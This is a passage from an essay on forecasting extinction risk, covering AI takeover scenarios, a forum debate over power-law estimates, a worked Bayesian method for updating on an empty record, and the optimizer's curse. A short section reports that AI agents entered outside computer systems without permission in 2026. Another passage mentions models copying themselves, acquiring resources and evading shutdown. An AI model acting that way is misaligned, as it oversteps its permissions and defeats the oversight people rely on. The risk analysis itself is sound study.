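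Forecasters also disagreed about what would happen to the survivors. Hadshar lists the argument that millions of people live in very remote places, and that killing them would take an AI system a lot of effort for little gain. The counterargument is that a system might kill them without looking for them, by using up resources that people need or by making the Earth uninhabitable, for example by lowering its temperature. Forecasters also thought that an AI system might use biological or nuclear weapons. If it did, people who would survive an ordinary pandemic or nuclear war would also survive the initial attack, and extinction would depend on what the system did next.

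The two sides are partly using the same name for different events. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a deliberate AI takeover that kills at least a tenth of humanity has a 95% chance of killing everyone, while any other AI catastrophe of that size has a 2% chance. The AI experts' ratio of 4 would then mean that about a quarter of AI catastrophes are takeovers, and the superforecasters' ratio would mean about a sixth. Someone could therefore accept the commenter's argument about takeovers and still expect most AI catastrophes to leave survivors.

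A formal model does not settle whether partial disasters are likely. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, assumes that some quantity, such as a system's computing power, causes no loss below a threshold and potentially enormous losses above it. The paper's general result requires the loss to be largest just past the threshold, which would leave little room for partial disasters. But in its worked example the loss starts near zero at the threshold and grows with distance from it, so small disasters can occur. The model contains no data that would favour either version.

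### The "239%" exchange

Michael Dickens took the commenter's view further in a discussion below *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, which he published in November 2024. He thought there was a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30% chance that extinction would quickly follow, which makes 6%. Another participant applied a power law with an exponent of 1.60, the average from fits to battle deaths in wars:

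0.06 × 10^1.60 ≈ 2.39

Dickens restated the result as a 239% chance that 10% of people die. Since a probability cannot exceed 100%, the figure should be read as an average of 2.39 such events in ten years. If the events occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 91%.

The exponent is almost certainly the wrong kind. Published fits to war deaths have density exponents between 1.35 and 1.74, so an average of 1.60 belongs with these, and the tail exponent is 0.60. The correct calculation is

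0.06 × 10^0.60 ≈ 0.24

or about 24%, which includes the 6% for extinction. This makes the objection to Dickens much weaker. With 2.39 expected events, a decade without one would have only a 9% chance. With 0.24, it would have a 79% chance and would say little against his estimate.

Dickens rejected the power law. He thought it might suit battle deaths, or deaths from many unrelated causes, but in the scenario he considered most likely, a superintelligent system kills either everyone or nobody. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at about 1 in 1,000 over the decade. He suggested this could happen if a country handed its nuclear arsenal to an AI system that then attacked cities. The other participant pointed out that events killing at least 10% include extinction, so their probability must be at least 6%. The 1 in 1,000 figure therefore makes sense only if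 it excludes extinction.

On that reading, Dickens thought extinction about 60 times as likely as a partial catastrophe, while the tournament's AI experts thought a partial catastrophe three times as likely as extinction. His view requires near certainty that misuse, accidents and rival systems will rarely kill hundreds of millions of people. That is a much stronger claim than that a hostile superintelligence would leave no survivors.

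Dickens's opponent had estimated the chance of extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100 at 0.004%. He thought that even a power law would tend to overestimate the risk, because real tails usually fall faster near the top. Dickens answered that even for someone 99% confident in his opponent's model, other models would account for most of the total probability. If the remaining 1% goes to a model with a 6% chance of extinction, it contributes 0.06%, or 15 times the original estimate.

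### Unauthorised access by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, entered outside computer systems without permission. A count of deaths would miss these incidents, but they could still be smaller versions of a catastrophe if they lie on the same causal path. They lie on that path if the feared catastrophe is an AI system getting past its controls while pursuing a goal that nobody approved, but hardly do if it is a system that behaves well until it can take over.

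Any present-day record may also be limited evidence of future risk. titotal argues that an analysis of deaths caused by AI so far would cover current technology, while people worry about future systems that may be very different. But in the study that Karger describes, the sceptics said their estimate of the risk by 2100 would rise from 0.1% to about 1% if independent evaluators concluded that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Entering an outside system without permission is not enough to show all of those abilities.

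## Building the prior step by step

A forecaster can build the estimate in steps so that readers can see how much of it comes from the mechanism, how much from the record and how much from a hunch. Readers can't tell this from a bare percentage. The forecaster first describes how the danger would kill people, then divides probability between a continuum mechanism and a threshold mechanism. The next step is to pick the smallest event that people would surely have noticed, measure the exposure, and update on whether such an event has happened. Finally, the forecaster changes each assumption to see how much the estimate changes.

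*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) used a similar procedure to forecast when someone will build artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Davidson had to decide when serious attempts began, what counted as one attempt, and how much weight to give to several rival models, including one in which the goal is impossible. He then shifted weight towards the models that made the lack of success so far most likely.

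### The mechanism and its weights

In an invented example, farmers have used an engineered soil microbe for 50 years, and a mutant strain could ruin harvests. In the worst case, the resulting famine would kill everyone. So far, no famine caused by the microbe has killed 0.1% of humanity or more.

The forecaster traces the path from mutation to extinction and asks what could stop the strain at each point. If quarantine, climate or a resistant crop could halt it after one district, one country or one continent, the mechanism is a continuum. If the strain would spread unnoticed through the world's soil and only later destroy crops everywhere at once, the mechanism is a threshold. Suppose the forecaster finds the first story more convincing and gives it 70% and the second 30%.

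The forecaster has to base these weights on the mechanism, not on the number of hypotheses. Equal weights on two types give the threshold a 50% probability. But if the forecaster splits the continuum into three versions with different exponents and weights all four hypotheses equally, the threshold drops to 25% without any new evidence about microbes. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) lists this sensitivity to regrouping among the standard criticisms of uniform priors.

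Each type also needs a value for k, the number of events of at least the chosen size per extinction. For events that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, k is 1,000 if the tail exponent is 1.0 and 63 if it is 0.6. Under the threshold mechanism, every event that reaches 0.1% kills everyone, so k is 1.

### The event and the exposure

People would investigate a famine that killed 0.1% of humanity, but they might wrongly blame a drought for one a tenth that size. The forecaster therefore counts only events that kill at least 0.1% of humanity.

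Fifty calendar years is the simplest measure of exposure, but it may not be the best. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of building general AI by 2036 was 4% when he counted each calendar year as an attempt, 8% when he counted researchers' working years, and 15% when he counted increases in computing power. For the microbe, the equivalent would be the area of farmland treated. If farmers treated most of that area only recently, the 50 years might be equivalent to far fewer years at today's level of use. The example starts with the full 50 years and returns to this question later.

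### Updating on silence

The forecaster gives the extinction rate an exponential prior with a mean of 3% per century. This prior puts a 63% chance on a rate below 3% and a 5% chance on a rate above 9%. For now, the prior is the same under both mechanisms.

The exponential is the maximum-entropy distribution for a positive quantity with a known mean. Roughly, it assumes as little as possible beyond that mean. Semkow (2023) compared several priors for detectors that have counted no events and found that a maximum-entropy prior had the smallest bias. Davidson, however, came to distrust priors chosen for theoretical virtues of this kind and would rather base them on a broad class of similar cases.

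The exponential is also the gamma prior from the discussion of exposure, with a equal to 1 and b equal to 33.3 centuries. With E again equal to k times the exposure, the estimated extinction rate after a silent period is

1/(b + E)

and the chance of the silence, averaged over all the rates the forecaster considered possible, is

b/(b + E)

For a continuum with an exponent of 1.0, E is 1,000 × 0.5, or 500 centuries. The estimate is 1/533.3, or about 0.19% per century, and the chance of observing no events was 33.3/533.3, or 6.25%. The table gives the results for a forecaster who is certain of the mechanism.

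| Mechanism | k | E, in centuries | Chance of 50 silent years | Extinction rate per century, after starting at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuum, exponent 1.0 | 1,000 | 500 | 6.25% | 0.19% |
| Continuum, exponent 0.6 | 63 | 31.5 | 51% | 1.5% |
| Threshold | 1 | 0.5 | 98.5% | 2.96% |

The estimate stays above zero no matter how much time passes without an event. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) uses the same method for sudden failures on a power grid, so wind farms with no failures in four years still count in the risk calculation.

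### Mixing the two mechanisms

The forecaster with 70% on the continuum and 30% on the threshold has to update the weights as well as the rates. Each weight is multiplied by the chance of the silence under that mechanism:

continuum: 0.70 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.044

threshold: 0.30 × 0.985 ≈ 0.296

These add up to about 0.339. The threshold's new weight is its share of that total, 0.296/0.339, or about 87%. The new estimate is the weighted average of the two updated rates:

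0.87 × 2.96% + 0.13 × 0.19% ≈ 2.6%

Fifty years without an event have therefore barely lowered the estimate, even though the forecaster initially thought that smaller versions of the danger were probably common. The next table shows the same calculation for other starting weights, with an exponent of 1.0 for the continuum.

| Weight on the continuum at the start | Weight on the threshold after the silence | Extinction rate per century, after starting at 3% |
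|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 2.8% |
| 70% | 87% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 64% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 14% | 0.57% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | 0.23% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.19% |

The silence halves the estimate only if the forecaster starts about 95% sure of the continuum. Even a 1% chance of a threshold triples the final figure, from 0.19% to 0.57%. Anyone using Tobias's argument against a high estimate therefore needs strong reasons to rule out a threshold, not just reasons to think a continuum is more likely.

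### Varying the assumptions

The forecaster now changes one input at a time and repeats the calculation for two of the starting weights.

| Change | Estimate with 70% on the continuum | Estimate with 99% on the continuum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 0.57% |
| Exponent of 0.6 instead of 1.0 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Exposure worth six years instead of 50 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| People would recognise only one in ten smaller events | 2.1% | 1.2% |
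| Wider prior with the same mean (gamma with a = 0.5) | 2.1% | 0.24% |
| Starting mean of 0.3% instead of 3% | 0.21% | 0.12% |

The second, third and fourth rows all weaken the evidence from silence. Weakening it raises the estimate in the last column, as one would expect, but lowers it in the middle column, because silence also makes the continuum itself less likely, which moves the estimate back towards the threshold's 3%. With 70% on the continuum, the estimate falls to 2.1% after about six silent years, and further silence then raises it to 2.6% by the fiftieth year.

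Someone who can't choose between 70% and 99% should report the result for each, because an average would hide how much the result depends on that choice. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* likewise gives a range of possible rates for robot failures that nobody has yet observed.

### What to hold equal

All these results depend on the forecaster's assumption that both mechanisms have the same prior for the extinction rate. Under the continuum, an extinction rate of 3% per century implies 30 events per century that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, or 15 in the past 50 years. Under the threshold, the same rate implies 0.015 such events in the past 50 years. The absence of such famines counts so heavily against the continuum because, under this assumption, the continuum predicts so many of them.

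The forecaster could instead give both mechanisms the same prior for the rate of events of any size from 0.1% upwards. Suppose this prior is exponential with a mean of 0.1 events per century. The chance of 50 years without an event is then about 95% under either mechanism, so observing no events leaves their weights unchanged. The extinction rates now differ from the start. The rate is 10% per century under the threshold, where every event is an extinction, and 0.01% under the continuum, where only one event in 1,000 is.

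| Held equal under both mechanisms | Weight on the continuum at the start | Estimate before the silence | Estimate after it | Weight on the threshold after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction rate | 70% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 87% |
| Extinction rate | 99% | 3.0% | 0.57% | 14% |
| Event rate | 70% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 30% |
| Event rate | 99% | 0.11% | 0.10% | 1% |

With equal event rates, the forecaster's opinion about the mechanism affects the estimate before any evidence arrives. Raising the weight on the continuum from 70% to 99% cuts the starting estimate from 3% to 0.11%. A record without events then changes the estimate little, and a longer one can't raise it. With equal extinction rates, the same change of opinion has no effect until the forecaster looks at the record.

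Neither version is more neutral, because a prior that treats two mechanisms alike in one quantity treats them differently in another. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* describes a similar problem with uniform priors, which stop being uniform when someone expresses the same unknown in different terms. The forecaster should choose between the versions based on what they knew at the start.

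Giving the two mechanisms equal extinction rates makes sense for someone whose information is about extinction as a whole. Tobias, for example, started with Ord's 3% and asked what else it implied. The two mechanisms are then competing possible explanations for the same total.

Assuming equal event rates makes sense when you know how often the danger starts but not where it stops. For example, if inspectors have counted how often mutant strains of the microbe escape from treated fields, that count is the same whichever mechanism is right. The astronomical record of asteroids and the weighted record of partial reactor failures provide this kind of information.

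A forecaster who begins with an extinction figure should check how many events it implies. A 3% extinction rate and an exponent of 1.0 together imply 15 famines in 50 years. If the forecaster would have found that prediction absurd before looking at the record, they never believed both numbers together, and should lower the extinction rate under the continuum before updating. Otherwise the absence of famines will count against the continuum, even though nobody who believes in it would have predicted so many.

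A forecaster may also hold both kinds of belief at once. If she is 99% sure of the continuum, starts from an overall extinction rate of 3%, and assumes equal event rates, the common event rate must be about 2.7 per century. The absence of events then leaves the weights unchanged but lowers the estimated extinction rate to about 1.3%, more than twice the 0.57% that results from assuming equal extinction rates.

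### Where the starting figure comes from

In the table of varied assumptions, a tenfold cut in the starting figure makes more difference than any other change, whether 70% or 99% is on the continuum. Davidson also found that his results depended most on the probability he gave to success on the first attempt. Decades of AI research without success were not strong enough evidence on their own to bring the chance of success by 2036 below about 5%, so a lower figure had to come mainly from doubts that somebody would have held before the research began.

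Ord's estimates are an obvious source for a starting figure, but they are not priors. If he allowed for the absence of small engineered pandemics, a forecaster who updates his figure on that absence counts it twice. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes him telling readers that the numbers are there "to show the right order of magnitude". The optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest estimates to be too high, casts doubt on whether they do.

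Smith and Winkler (2006) coined the name in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior, which can also change which option ranks highest.

titotal built a model of what this could do to a ranking of threats to humanity. It has three steps:

1. Draw the true extinction probabilities of 100 threats from a power law with a tail exponent of 1.0 (titotal gives the density exponent, 2), starting at 1 in 10 million.
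2. Multiply each one by a random error. About 68% of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, and too high is as likely as too low.
3. Rank the estimates and compare the highest with the true probability of that threat.

In one run, the top threat seemed to have a 6.64% chance of causing extinction, but its true chance was 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000, which titotal summarises as more than 50,000.

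The overestimate depends heavily on the inputs. It was about 1,000-fold with ten threats and about a million-fold with 1,000 threats. Making the typical error ten times larger made the overestimate roughly 100 times larger. Even when the evaluators underestimated threats by a factor of 1,000 on average, they still overestimated the top one about tenfold. By changing several inputs at once, titotal could produce anything from an underestimate to a trillion-fold overestimate.

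Another version contained 50 threats whose estimates were typically off by a factor of ten and 50 whose estimates were typically off by a factor of 100. In the median case, the top threat in the group with larger errors looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat in the other group, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. A commenter, MaxReith, noted that the threat with the highest estimate is still the best one to work on when all the errors are the same size. When the errors differ in size, another threat may be a better choice.

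The sharpest criticism came from dan.pandori, who thought the choice of inputs fully explained the result. In the run titotal displayed, the true probabilities differed by a factor of a little over 100, while the estimates spread over more than ten orders of magnitude. dan.pandori thought the probabilities of real threats differ by far more than a factor of 100 and that real errors are probably smaller, though he called the second claim very weak. When titotal reran the model with a density exponent of 1.5 and a typical error of about 30-fold, the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

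Jack_S objected that the model leaves out highly probable threats by assumption and leaves no room to learn from evidence. On the first point, a tail exponent of 1.0 and a minimum probability of 1 in 10 million mean that only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability of 1% or more. A list of 100 threats therefore has about a 0.1% chance of containing one. Anyone who accepts this prior has nearly ruled out Ord's higher figures before considering any argument about pathogens or AI.

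titotal concedes that the power law is the weakest part of the model. The evidence for power laws compares small and large events of one kind, such as earthquakes, but the model applies one to the differences between kinds of danger. Another commenter, Jim Buhler, asked where such a prior could come from. People who compare health charities know roughly how effective charities usually are, so they can be suspicious of a surprisingly high estimate. Nobody has a similar record for dangers that might cause extinction.

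The estimates alone can't supply the missing prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes Smith and Winkler's method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can use a set of estimates to learn how much the true values vary. But estimates vary both because the threats differ and because people make mistakes. Without a separate measure of the mistakes, titotal and dan.pandori can look at the same estimates and disagree about how much of the variation is error.

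### Correcting the 3%

A forecaster can apply Smith and Winkler's remedy directly to the 3% in the microbe example. Let F be the typical error, so that about 68% of estimates are within a factor of F of the truth. With a tail exponent of 1.0 for the true probabilities, the average true probability behind an estimate is the estimate divided by

e^((ln F)²/2)

as long as the result stays far above the smallest probability in the model. The number of threats doesn't appear in the formula. If the errors are independent, a 3% estimate needs the same correction whether it came top of a long list or was the only one anybody made. This also answers people who say that the curse can't affect them because they never ranked anything.

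| Typical error | Smallest true probability | Average true probability behind a 3% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1 in 10 million | 1.6% |
| Factor of 10 | 1 in 10 million | 0.2% |
| Factor of 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.14% |
| Factor of 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.002% |

The last two rows come from the full calculation because the formula fails that close to the minimum, and the last row uses titotal's inputs. The minimum doesn't affect how many times too high the top estimate tends to be, but when someone corrects a particular figure, raising the minimum from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 makes the corrected figure about 70 times higher.

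The last row is also much less extreme than the median overestimate suggests. Under those inputs, the median true probability behind a 3% estimate is about 1 in 2.6 million, so the estimate is nearly 80,000 times too high. The average true probability is about 1 in 50,000, so by that measure the estimate is about 1,500 times too high. A few of the threats that receive a 3% estimate are that dangerous, and they account for most of the average. A forecaster who needs a probability should use the average, for the same reason as when averaging over curves for the severity of wars.

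Errors of a factor of three, the size Ord allowed for, would barely matter here, but Aird suspected much larger ones. With a typical error of a factor of ten, the forecaster in the microbe example should start at 0.2% per century instead of 3%. Fifty years without a famine of that size then lower the estimate to about 0.15% if the forecaster puts 70% on the continuum, and to 0.10% with 99%, assuming equal extinction rates. The absence of famines is weaker evidence than before, because even the continuum now predicts an average of only one such famine in 50 years.
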